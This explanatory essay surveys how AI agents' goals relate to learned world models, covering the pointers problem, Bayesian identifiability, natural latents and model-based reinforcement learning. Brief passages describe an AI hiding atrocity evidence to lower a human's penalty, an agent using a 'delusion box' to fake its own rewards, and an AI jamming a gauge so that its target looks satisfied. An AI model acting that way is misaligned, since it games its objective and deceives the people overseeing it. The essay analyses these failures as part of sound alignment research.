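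This might be worse than an undefined goal, because the agent's calculation runs without error and its designers get no warning. Designers of advanced systems also probably won't write a prior and a utility function by hand in shared terms, since current systems learn their representations from data.

### The pointers problem

Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* raises the same difficulty for human values. The inputs to human values are latent variables in people's own mental models, such as trees, cars and other people. The pointers problem is to work out what those variables correspond to in the world, or in another agent's model, and what "correspond" means.

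Some variables in a person's model, such as ghosts and perpetual motion machines, probably correspond to nothing in the world. "Tree" seems more likely to correspond to something real, because examining one tree helps anyone predict others. Wentworth and Lorell later studied when different models must share such variables. When a variable has no real counterpart, a helpful AI may make wrong predictions if it uses the person's model, but a better model may not contain the inputs to the person's values.

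Even a variable with a clear counterpart causes trouble if the AI learns only from a person's estimate of it. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is under way in a place that gets little attention, and the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks this world about as high as a peaceful one. The person ranks other worlds low because their pictures include news photographs of mass graves. The AI may conclude that the person wants atrocities to stay out of the news.

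Suppose the chance of an atrocity is 10%, the pictures reveal half of all atrocities, and the person marks a world down by 1 only if the pictures reveal one. The average penalty is then 0.05. Halving the chance of an atrocity would lower the penalty to 0.025. Hiding nine tenths of the evidence would lower it to 0.005 without preventing any atrocities. The harder an AI searches for ways to lower the penalty, the more likely it is to find the hiding strategy, so the distortion is systematic.

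An ideal reasoner who knew how the AI selected the pictures would allow for missing evidence. Real people lack the information and processing power to do this for whole worlds. Wentworth considers asking them to rank the AI's possible actions instead, but then they have to predict the consequences. Some actions may not fit into their models of the world, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern person's. An AI cannot solve the problem by watching what people do either, because someone's choices give no information about how much they value the happiness of strangers whom those choices never affect.

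One response is that the AI should adopt the person's prior along with the person's values. If an AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese, its plans may be untrustworthy even if it has a perfect copy of someone's utility function. And if the person has good reason to trust a machine-learned model, an AI that reasons from the person's prior will trust it too, so it can still use the model. Because many human beliefs are badly wrong, supporters mean the prior that people would endorse on reflection. That prior would also cover how people want to revise their values when it turns out, for example, that there are no ghosts. Nobody yet has a way to extract such a prior.

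### Why more data may not help

The central claim of this view has a short proof. Divide a hypothesis into two parts, $a$ and $b$, and suppose that the probability of the data $D$ depends only on $a$, so that $P(D \mid a, b) = P(D \mid a)$. For any $a$ that gives the data some probability, Bayes' rule yields

$$P(b \mid a, D) = \frac{P(D \mid a, b)\,P(b \mid a)}{P(D \mid a)} = \frac{P(D \mid a)\,P(b \mid a)}{P(D \mid a)} = P(b \mid a)$$

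The posterior for $b$ given $a$ equals the prior for $b$ given $a$, no matter how many readings $D$ contains. In the hidden tank example, $a$ is whatever produces the sensor readings and $b$ is whether the tank is full. Since $a$ is the same in both programs, the probability that the tank is empty stays at 1/5 or 4/5, depending on the programming language.

The proof holds $a$ fixed. An agent that is also uncertain about $a$ averages over it:

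$$P(b \mid D) = \sum_a P(b \mid a)\,P(a \mid D)$$

So data can change the agent's opinion of $b$ indirectly, if the prior links $b$ to $a$. A doctor with no test for a disease can still learn something about whether a patient has it from the patient's age. But how much the doctor's opinion changes depends on existing beliefs about how age relates to the disease, and more evidence about the patient's age cannot correct those beliefs. Florens and Simoni (2021) show in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* how averaging over the identified part in this way makes data informative about the rest.

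Statisticians have argued for decades about how much this matters. San Martín and González (2010), in *Bayesian identifiability*, quote Dennis Lindley's 1971 remark that lack of identifiability "causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach". Lindley was right that a Bayesian can always compute a posterior from a proper prior. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, replies that there is no "Bayesian free lunch", because the posterior for some quantities will be identical to the prior. This is a serious problem for an agent whose objective depends on one of those quantities.

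### A survey with missing results

Data often narrow a quantity to a range without determining its exact value. Statisticians then call the quantity partially identified and the range its identified set. Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, discusses an HIV survey of 787 people in which 52 tested positive, 699 tested negative and 36 results were missing. The share of the sample with HIV could be anywhere from 6.6%, if all the missing results were negative, to 11.2%, if all were positive.

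Gustafson starts with a prior that treats every possible share of positives among the missing results as equally likely. The posterior for that share is identical to the prior, whatever the dataset. A survey of millions with the same proportions would remove nearly all the sampling error, but HIV prevalence could still be anywhere from 6.6% to 11.2%, and the best estimate would be the midpoint, 8.9%. If people who suspected they had HIV had avoided getting their results, that estimate would be too low, however many people took part.

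An unidentified variable is harmless when every value the data allow leads to the same choice. A health service that would fund a clinic if prevalence exceeded 5% can go ahead despite the missing results, because the whole range lies above 5%. If the threshold were 10%, the missing results would matter. Gustafson's even-handed prior would give about a 26% chance that prevalence exceeded 10%, while someone who assumed that results went missing at random would estimate prevalence at 6.9% and, with a large enough survey, be almost certain that it was below 10%.

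A prior can also create the appearance of evidence. Gustafson considers an investigator who gives equal weight to two models, one in which results go missing at random and one in which they may not. Data on observed results cannot directly test whether results go missing at random, but after the survey the missing-at-random model has a weight of 0.79. The weight shifted because the two priors implied different numbers of missing results. Under the prior for the more permissive model, roughly half the results would be expected to be missing, so the small number missing counted against that model. If half had been missing in a large survey, the evidence would have favoured the permissive model by about three to two.

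Averaging the two models can still be worthwhile. In Gustafson's calculations for unlimited data, averaging reduces the typical error by 16% if the random model is right about half the time, but increases it by 12% if the random model is never right. The data again do not settle which case applies.

Some statisticians therefore want to show readers which conclusions come from the prior. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, prove that with large samples, Bayesian credible sets leave out part of the estimated identified set. In the HIV example, a 90% interval based on the even-handed prior would run from about 6.8% to 11.0%, although the data cannot rule out 11.1%. Moon and Schorfheide recommend reporting the identified set and the relevant part of the prior alongside the usual interval.

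*Uncertain identification* similarly warns that even an apparently uninformative prior can make results look more informative than they are. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) avoids this problem by putting a prior only on what the data can determine and computing a posterior for the identified set. This is an honest way to report what the data show, but an agent still has to choose an action.

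### Choosing without a prior on the hidden variable

Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2022), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, propose a rule for choices whose payoffs the data can only partly determine. They point out that an ordinary Bayesian decision depends on the prior even with unlimited data. Their rule averages over uncertainty about the part the data can identify and takes the worst case for the rest. It uses regret, which is how much less an action achieves than the best action would have.

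Suppose the benefit of acting lies somewhere between $L$ and $U$, where $L$ is negative and $U$ positive. The worst regret from not acting is $U$, and the worst regret from acting is $-L$. If the agent knows both limits, the rule is to act when

$$U + L \ge 0$$

Filling the hidden tank gains 2 if it is empty and loses 1 if it is full. The sum is 1, so the agent fills the tank, whichever programming language its designers used. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) studies rules that may also act with some probability, or treat only a fraction of a population. An agent that filled two thirds of such tanks at random would have an expected regret of 2/3 per tank, whether they were all full or all empty. Always filling has a worst-case regret of 1 per tank.

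The rule removes the prior on the hidden variable, but it needs limits on what that variable could be. Christensen and colleagues apply it to a decision about job training for young Germans, using 14 randomised trials in other populations. To set these limits, they assume that the effect of training differs between two populations by at most a constant $C$ times a measure of how different the populations are. With the value from earlier work, 0.025, no possible effect was consistent with all the trial estimates, so they used 0.25. Data can show that such a constant is too small, but not how much larger it should be.

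The limits would be far wider for an agent with a universal prior. Among all the programs that fit its history, some predict an enormous loss if it fills the tank, and others predict an equally enormous loss if it doesn't. A rule based only on the worst case therefore can't settle whether to fill the tank. Someone has to exclude some of these programs or weight them, which brings back the prior.

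### Goals defined on a learned model

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace its own observations. They argued that an agent rewarded according to its observations would use the box to show itself the highest possible reward. Hibbard later proposed model-based utility functions, which evaluate the inferred state of the environment, to prevent agents from deceiving themselves.

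In one of Hibbard's examples of a model-based agent, the environment has three on-off variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$. The sensors show $s$ and $v$. At each step $r$ takes the previous value of $s$, and $v$ takes the previous value of $r$. The variable $s$ follows a fixed rule 99% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. The agent scores 1 whenever its output matches "the environment variable that is not observed", which is $r$. It could overwrite its sensors but doesn't, because it would then lose track of $s$ and guess $r$ less accurately. In another example, the agent earns an average of 0.875 per step by watching its sensor and 0.5 by overwriting it.

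So the proposal makes agents care about accurate beliefs, at least in an environment they cannot predict perfectly. It works in the first example because the agent's observations identify the hidden variable. The agent saw the current value of $r$ one step earlier, as $s$.

It helps much less when several programs fit the same history. Hibbard's agent keeps only the program with the highest posterior weight,

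$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_q P(h \mid q)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where $h$ is the history. With the tank, this means keeping the 10-bit program in which the tank is full and discarding the 12-bit one. An agent that averaged over both would fill the tank if the loss from leaving it empty were greater than 5, because the chance that it is empty is 1/5. Hibbard's agent would leave it alone even if that loss were a million. A designer could restore the average, but the decision would still depend on program length.

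Simplicity can also determine what the goal refers to. In Hibbard's first example, replacing $r$ with a variable $\tilde r$ that is on whenever $r$ is off, and adjusting the other rules to match, gives a program that predicts the same observations. Hibbard's agent rejects this program because its extra "not" operations make it longer. In a language whose basic operation copies the opposite of a value, the program with $\tilde r$ would be shorter. The agent would then match its output to $\tilde r$ and do the opposite of what it did before at every step, while still achieving a perfect score according to its own model.

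Hibbard regards a specification of the goal as a prior assumption about the environment, but expects people who design agents for the physical world to know enough about it to write specifications that match the right variable. If the goal were to keep John Smith healthy, they could supply a name, an address and photographs, and the agent could keep learning until it found a match. These details help because they connect the goal to evidence, as a gauge on the tank would, but they help only while some sensor can detect John Smith.

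## The view that good predictors arrive at shared variables

Hibbard's way of specifying a goal works only if the agent forms some variable for John Smith that a name and photographs can pick out. Wentworth and Lorell want a general reason to expect such variables. They observe that people understand each other, even though they accept the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's point that models with very different internals can make identical predictions. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before hearing it. Researchers also find variables inside neural networks that people can interpret, and engineers have some success in merging separate networks. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that shared concepts are largely the default.

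If good predictors arrive at shared variables, the mismatch between prior and objective may matter less than it seems. Every hypothesis that predicted well would contain the variables people use to state their goals, whatever the prior favoured, so a goal could be translated from one model to another. The evidence is only suggestive, partly because researchers who look for interpretable variables are bound to notice the ones they can interpret. Wentworth and Lorell therefore looked for conditions that would guarantee a translation.

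### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Their models, $M^A$ and $M^B$, agree about two observable parts of it, $X_1$ and $X_2$, which might be two places or two periods of time:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid M^A) = P(X_1, X_2 \mid M^B)$$

Alice and Bob may have learned from different data and disagree about everything else. Each explains the observations with a latent variable, $\Lambda^A$ for Alice and $\Lambda^B$ for Bob. Alice wants to know when $\Lambda^A$ is certain to be a function of $\Lambda^B$, whichever latent Bob uses, since that function would translate his latent into hers.

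The answer depends on two conditions. A latent satisfies mediation if it accounts for the whole connection between the two parts, so that for anyone who knows the latent, $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

It satisfies redundancy if either part alone is enough to work out its value:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

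In practice, redundancy usually holds only approximately, so the requirement becomes $H(\Lambda \mid X_i) \le \varepsilon$ for each part. Here $H(\Lambda \mid X_i)$ is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about $\Lambda$, in bits, that remains once $X_i$ is known. (A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit.) Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in a sealed container is an example. Anyone can estimate it from either end of the container, and given the temperature, the detailed movements of molecules at the two ends are nearly independent.

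A biased coin shows how the approximation works. Let $X_1$ be the first thousand tosses and $X_2$ the next thousand. The coin's bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the tosses are independent given the bias. How closely it satisfies redundancy depends on how precisely the bias is specified. Suppose every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. After a thousand tosses, the average uncertainty over whether the coin favours heads falls from 1 bit to about 0.04. The uncertainty over which tenth of the range contains the bias falls from 3.3 bits to about 0.3, and over which hundredth, from 6.6 bits to about 2.3.

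### The translation theorem

Suppose Alice's latent satisfies redundancy and Bob's satisfies mediation. Then Alice's latent is a function of Bob's.

Given any value of Bob's latent, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. Both equal Alice's latent, so they take any particular value with the same probability $p$. Because they are independent, exactly one of them takes that value with probability $2p(1-p)$. This must be 0 because the two are always equal, so $p$ is 0 or 1. Each value of Bob's latent therefore determines the value of Alice's.

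The result survives small errors in the two conditions. If mediation fails by at most $\varepsilon_{med}$ bits and redundancy by at most $\varepsilon_{red}$, then

$$H(\Lambda^A \mid \Lambda^B) \le \varepsilon_{med} + 2\varepsilon_{red}$$

Wentworth and Lorell apply this to the majority result in the first thousand coin tosses. Someone who sees only the second thousand has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about that result. The bias mediates exactly, so the theorem implies that anyone who knows the bias is uncertain about the majority result by at most about 0.12 bits.

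If Alice's and Bob's latents both satisfy both conditions, each is a function of the other, and translation works in both directions.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse, that if Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob could use, it must satisfy the natural latent conditions. The setup already requires both agents' latents to mediate between $X_1$ and $X_2$, so only redundancy remains to be shown. Bob may use $X_1$ itself as his latent, because someone who already knows $X_1$ learns nothing more about $X_2$ by looking at $X_1$ again. Alice's latent must then be a function of $X_1$. Bob could equally have chosen $X_2$, so her latent must also be a function of $X_2$, and a latent that is a function of each variable alone is redundant. Wentworth and Lorell therefore describe the natural latent conditions as the most general ones that guarantee translation, "absent further constraints"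 on Bob.

Real systems have further constraints, such as limited memory, that might lead them to shared variables. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, meaning that every other mediator contains its information. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems that must pass their predictions through a narrow channel to keep this information and drop the rest. This is an intuition about learning that they do not prove.

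In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice thinks a series of numbers comes from a biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large neural network. A researcher finds a group of activations in the network that mediates between the first hundred numbers and the next hundred. Those activations must approximately encode the die's bias, possibly along with other things. Alice could work out how they encode it by fixing the activations, having the network generate numbers, and estimating the bias from those numbers.

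Redundancy helps with the symmetry problem in de Blanc's method, which could match a hidden coin's heads to tails and fit just as well. It ties Alice's variable to observations that both agents label the same way, so a translation cannot reverse the variable. However, the theorem doesn't apply to the coin in the sealed box, because that coin doesn't affect any observation.

### The cost of noise

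Exact natural latents are fragile. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) relates them to two older measures of what a pair of observers have in common. In 1973 Peter Gács and János Körner measured how much information each observer could extract alone while being certain the other would extract the same thing. In 1975 Aaron Wyner measured the least information that fully explains the correlation between their observations. An exact natural latent exists only when the two measures are equal.

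If $X_1$ is a fair coin toss and $X_2$ is a copy of it, both measures equal 1 bit and the toss is a natural latent. If the copy is replaced with a fresh toss 1% of the time, each observation still gives 0.955 bits of information about the other, but the observers can no longer be certain of agreeing on anything informative. The first measure therefore falls to zero, and there is no longer an exact natural latent.

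An approximate shared variable remains, but even a very large amount of data may not remove its error. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) considers two observers who each see a long run of rolls of the same biased die. If the first observer also saw the second run, the amount of data would double and the variance of the estimated bias would halve. This would add $\frac12 \log_2 2$, or half a bit, of information about the bias, so each observer's own run lacks about half a bit however long the runs are.

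This is harmless for most goals. After a million coin tosses, the missing half bit concerns differences of roughly 0.0005 in the coin's bias, and few decisions depend on differences that small.

### Tiny mixtures

The theorem allows for errors in the two conditions, but it assumes that Alice and Bob agree exactly about the observations. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an earlier post in the same line of research, shows that the result can fail badly when they agree only approximately.

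Suppose a channel carries a message of a million random bits. $X_1$ is the message sent and $X_2$ is the message received. Alice is almost certain that the channel works perfectly, and assigns a probability of $2^{-50}$, about one in a quadrillion, to it producing unrelated noise instead. Bob assigns the reverse probabilities.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the channel copies the message | $1 - 2^{-50}$ | $2^{-50}$ |
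| Probability that the output is unrelated | $2^{-50}$ | $1 - 2^{-50}$ |
| Approximate natural latent | The message | Nothing |
| Information in the latent | 1,000,000 bits | 0 bits |

For Alice, the message is a natural latent because anyone can read it at either end. Bob sees almost no connection between the ends, so for him a latent that contains no information meets both conditions for a natural latent. Each agent's latent meets the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agents' predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction, yet their latents differ by a million bits. A longer message could make this difference arbitrarily large while the divergence stayed at 50 bits. If Alice's goal is about the message's content, nothing in Bob's latent corresponds to it.

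Alice and Bob make opposite predictions about whether the output will match the input, so it would be odd to say that they nearly agree, even though 50 bits is small compared with a million. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* gives the programme's reply that the agents could in principle resolve such differences by experiment. In this example, one test would be enough. If the received message matched the one sent, Bob would have almost a million bits of evidence that the channel works, against his 50-bit prior.

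This is a good reply when someone can run the test. It is weaker for events that happen only once, and for agents like the ones Leike and Hutter describe, whose prior keeps them from ever trying the action that would correct that prior.

In the discussion of *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, one of the programme's researchers says that a version based on the universal prior avoids the tiny-mixtures problem. This version adds the difference between the two agents' priors, in bits, to the error. An extra error of 50 bits hardly matters for a million-bit message, but it would make the guarantee worthless for a yes-or-no variable, such as whether a tank is empty, which contains at most 1 bit.

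### A withdrawn proof

In an earlier version of the theory, a natural latent could contain some randomness of its own. Redundancy meant only that $X_2$ added almost nothing to what $X_1$ revealed about the latent. This covered more cases but gave a weaker guarantee, which Wentworth and Lorell found unsatisfying. They switched to latents that each part of the observations nearly determines. They believed they had shown that this lost no generality, because whenever an approximate natural latent of the noisy kind existed, one of the stricter kind did too.

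In an update to their post announcing the paper, Wentworth and Lorell report that this proof had a fatal flaw and that the problem is still open. The translation theorem doesn't depend on the proof, but it may apply to fewer real concepts than they hoped, since many concepts are noisy. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* reports that its methods settle the problem only for variables with a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and leaves the details to a later post. The remaining hard cases resemble tiny mixtures.

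Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an error in another of the pair's proofs, about replacing a latent with a freshly sampled version. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) gives a new proof that measures approximation errors differently.

### Goals that fail the conditions

None of this implies that people's goals concern natural latents. The hidden tank fails redundancy completely, because no sensor reading reduces the uncertainty about its contents, which is 0.72 bits when P(empty) = 1/5. Bob's model could predict every reading without including a tank.

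Adding the gauge that is right nine times in ten changes this. If its errors are independent, a batch of nine readings leaves at most about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the tank's state, whatever the prior. The state is then redundant across two such batches and mediates between them, so it is an approximate natural latent. Any latent of Bob's that mediates between the batches must determine the tank's state to within about 0.02 bits.

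So the theorem helps with the pointers problem mainly where evidence could already determine the goal variable's value. In those cases, it shows that another agent's model will contain that variable in some form, even if the agent's designers never mentioned tanks. It cannot help with a goal such as the happiness of a person who vanished ten years ago.

The guarantee also covers only circumstances on which the agents agree. Suppose Bob is an AI that can jam the gauge so that it always shows "full". The readings would then no longer reveal the tank's contents, and Alice's earlier translation might follow the gauge instead of the liquid. An agent that searches for ways to make the translated variable look good may create such circumstances. Alice would need other evidence about the tank, such as its weight, and a reason to expect Bob not to tamper with that evidence.

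Many variables that translate are irrelevant to a given goal. A commenter on *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* objects that the theory does not pick out the variables that matter. The reply is that variables spread over more of the world tend to matter to more agents. Knowing what all cats have in common is useful in many places, whereas knowing one cat's genome is useful mostly near that cat, though a mouse living nearby has good reason to care about that particular cat.

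Wentworth and Lorell don't think natural latents are yet enough to describe human values. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* calls them a low-level tool and predicts that everyday concepts such as cars and trees will turn out to be more complicated structures built from several natural latents. Even where a natural latent exists, two agents have to work out which words refer to it.

### Why competent agents need predictive models

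Natural latents concern agents that already predict well. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect competent agents to have learned a good predictive model, even if nobody trained them to predict. It proves that an agent's choices across many goals contain enough information to reconstruct how its environment works.

The result assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent sees the full state. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ steps, such as reaching a state and then taking a certain action, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent doesn't act at random, and its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

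The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a tester wants to know how often a sticky door opens when the agent pushes it. The tester sets a goal with two options: either the door opens at most $k$ times in 20 pushes, or it opens more than $k$ times. The agent's first action commits it to one option. If a perfect agent bets on "more than 6" but also on "at most 7", the middle of the distribution is 7 openings in 20, so the probability is about 0.35. By repeating this for every state and action, the tester obtains a model of the whole environment. If the true probability of some transition is $P$ and the estimate is $\hat P$, then

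$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The error is at most about 0.075 for $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and goals of 101 steps, and at most about 0.0075 for goals of 10,001 steps. Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell as they mastered longer goals.

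This result supports the idea that the prior matters less as competence grows. An agent cannot succeed at enough long goals without learning the common transitions, whichever hypotheses it initially prefers, and a model of those transitions can serve other goals too. The result does not extend to agents that care only about the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that the behavior of even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

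The bound is also loose for rare events. For a transition with a probability of one in a thousand, the bound at 101 steps is about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself, so an agent could meet the required standard and still badly misjudge a rare accident. The theorem does not show that the agent uses the model to plan, or that its internal variables resemble the states the tester chose.

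Richens and colleagues' proof does not cover hidden variables. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to environments with hidden states and to agents that act at random, provided their failure rate $\delta$ is below one half. The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent.

This is possible because the goals still concern the hidden states. The agent must choose the right bet with its first action, which requires knowing the hidden probabilities. After that it can wander at random and may achieve the goal without knowing it. The theorem assumes that the agent succeeds at such goals and does not explain how it could learn enough to do so. If all states look the same, the agent cannot learn those probabilities from observation, so the knowledge would have to come from its prior or its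 designer. The proof also sets no deadline, and Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if the agent had to act quickly.

When the goals concern only observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. In the tank example, it could succeed at every goal about the sensor readings and still have no information about whether the tank is empty.

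## The view that a model should be fitted to the goal

Richens and colleagues' theorem applies to agents that succeed at many different goals. Most working systems have one job and too little capacity to model everything around them. Many engineers conclude that such a system should use its capacity for whatever its objective depends on, even when other parts of the world are easier to predict. Standard training instead rewards a world model for accurate predictions, whatever they are about, and a planner then uses the model to seek reward. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) traces the name "objective mismatch" to a 2020 paper by Nathan Lambert and colleagues, which found that more accurate models often did not lead to more reward.

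### The flicker and the alarm

Suppose a small controller has to predict two signals at every step. A background light is on half the time, and an alarm is on 2% of the time. Each follows its own fixed but irregular pattern, and the controller's model can store only one of these patterns. The controller can then predict that signal perfectly, but it has only the long-run frequency of the other. Before each step, the controller decides whether to press a button. Pressing gains 1 if the alarm comes on and loses 0.1 if it doesn't. The light doesn't affect the reward.

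Leaving out the flicker costs 1 bit of prediction loss per step, like guessing a fair coin. Leaving out the alarm costs much less, because "off" is nearly always right:

$$0.02\log_2\frac{1}{0.02} + 0.98\log_2\frac{1}{0.98} \approx 0.14 \text{ bits}$$

| What the model tracks | Prediction loss per step | Best average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| The flicker | 0.14 bits | 0 |
| The alarm | 1 bit | 0.02 |

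An agent that knows only the alarm's frequency would lose 0.078 per press on average, so it never presses. Fitting the model by likelihood therefore keeps the flicker but earns the agent no reward.

More data makes this outcome more certain. The flicker model gains about 0.86 bits on the alarm model at every step, so after about 117 steps the evidence would outweigh even prior odds of $2^{100}$ to 1 in favour of the alarm model. The limit on a universal predictor's total error does not apply here, because it assumes that one of the agent's hypotheses is true, and every hypothesis here leaves something out. This is a case of neglect, and a model that could represent both patterns would not have the problem.

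Fitting a model to irrelevant details can also make an agent choose the worse action. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that chooses between two actions by predicting a record of each one's outcome. Each record has one bit for the reward and ten irrelevant bits. The first action earns the reward 80% of the time and the second 30%, but the irrelevant bits are on 10% of the time for the first and 90% for the second. The model has one adjustable number per action, which it uses to predict all eleven bits. The best fit is the average, about 0.16 for the first action and 0.85 for the second, so the agent picks the second action every time. If the same model were fitted to the reward bit alone, the agent would pick the first.

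Lee and colleagues also point out that a prediction computed from what an agent already knows adds no new evidence. The best possible rule for choosing directly is therefore at least as good as any rule that first predicts what will happen. This holds for ideal rules, but a network of limited size may still choose better if it works through the intermediate steps.

Real images cause similar problems. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018) describes an image model that learned without information about the task. It reproduced detailed brick patterns on the walls of the game Doom, but in a car-racing game it failed to reproduce road tiles that mattered for driving. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that developers make the same mistake when they judge world models mainly by how realistic the predicted video looks.

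### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact definition of what a model has to get right. It relies on the Bellman update, a standard step in working out how good a policy is. A value function $v$ gives each state a number, usually an estimate of the total reward still to come. The Bellman update replaces that number with the expected immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state:

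$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\,\big]$$

Here the policy $\pi$ chooses the action $a$, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the immediate reward is 1, the next state is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the new value is $1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.5$. Repeating the update in every state leads to the policy's true values, whatever the starting values.

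A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if it gives the same Bellman updates:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

Suppose an action leads to places A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a model is acceptable if it gives the same expected value as the true probabilities for every function in a chosen set. If the only function in the set assigns 10 to A and B and 0 to C, any model that gives C a probability of 0.2 is acceptable, even one in which B never occurs. Adding a function that assigns 10 to A and 0 to B and C also requires the probability of A to be 0.5, so only the true probabilities are acceptable.

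The set of acceptable models shrinks as the sets of policies and functions grow. In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, the transition probabilities contain 39,600 free numbers. Grimm and colleagues' bound implies that matching ten independent functions under policies that cover every action leaves at most 36,000 of them free, and matching a hundred leaves none. If a model must match all functions under all policies, only the true model is acceptable, and an agent that cannot represent the true model has no acceptable model.

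They also prove that fitting by likelihood can miss an available value-equivalent model. In the flicker example, the model that tracks the alarm gives correct updates for every function that does not depend on the flicker, but fitting by likelihood selects the other model.

Requiring a model to be right for all functions is unnecessarily strict. Some functions could never be the true values of any policy, such as one that gives 1 to every state in which the light is on. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, therefore require only that the model give each policy its correct value function:

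$$\tilde v_\pi = v_\pi \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi$$

No policy's value depends on how the light flickers, so the model can have the light do anything. Even when $\Pi$ contains every policy, more than one model can now satisfy the definition, and the best policy in any of these models is also optimal in the real environment.

Matching only some policies is riskier, because a model may misjudge the best policy if $\Pi$ omits it. Including every deterministic policy would be enough, but with 100 states and 4 actions there are $4^{100}$. Practical systems match the policies they encounter during training. Grimm and colleagues argue that MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, approximately does this, because under mild assumptions its training reduces an upper bound on the error in value.

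Even an exactly value-equivalent model may be too large for a small agent. In *Deciding What to Model*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2022) have the agent look for a simplified environment that it can specify with as few bits of information about the real one as possible, while keeping the error in its Bellman updates below a chosen limit. Their example is an agent that faces $N$ separate problems at once, where problem $n$ gives a reward of at most $1/n$. The ordinary Bayesian agents they discuss try to learn all of them. With a million problems, the maximum total reward is about 14.4, and the first thousand problems account for about 7.5 of that, so an agent that learned only those would have access to about half the possible reward.

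This agent's prior and posterior still describe the real environment, and the objective determines only what the agent tries to learn next. Some other methods let the objective change the model's predictions.

### Four families of remedy

Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and sorted their solutions into four families. One family, distribution correction, gives more weight to some training examples, such as experience that resembles what the current policy would do or episodes that earned more reward. The model then maximises likelihood on the weighted data.

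Reweighting can improve predictions in situations that have become important, but it would not rank the alarm above the flicker. If each step with the alarm on had 49 times the weight of any other, the alarm would count as being on half the time. Leaving it out would then lose 1 bit, the same as leaving out the flicker. Leaving out a binary signal cannot lose more than that, so reweighting the alarm steps can at best produce a tie.

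Another family of methods, control as inference, assumes that success has already been observed and infers which actions and events would explain it. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to train a model and a policy together on one quantity that never exceeds the logarithm of the policy's true expected return. Raising that quantity therefore raises the guaranteed minimum for the return.

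The resulting model is deliberately optimistic. If nothing limits what it can represent, it gives a course of events $\tau$ the probability

$$q^*(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)\,R(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} p(\tau')\,R(\tau')}$$

where $p$ is the true probability and $R$ is the total reward. Suppose a gamble pays 10 with a probability of 10% and 1 otherwise. The model gives the large payment a probability of $1/1.9$, or about 53%. A planner that relied on this model alone would expect 5.7, although the true average is 1.9.

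The method corrects for this by subtracting a penalty when the policy relies on events that the model makes too probable. The penalty comes from a classifier that learns to distinguish real events from modelled ones, and the guarantee holds only if the classifier is as accurate as possible. Eysenbach and colleagues find that the optimism can help the agent explore. But the 53% is not a forecast, so anyone who reused the model to estimate risk would be badly misled. The classifier could also use a wrongly predicted flicker to recognise a modelled event, so the method still puts some pressure on the model to reproduce irrelevant detail.

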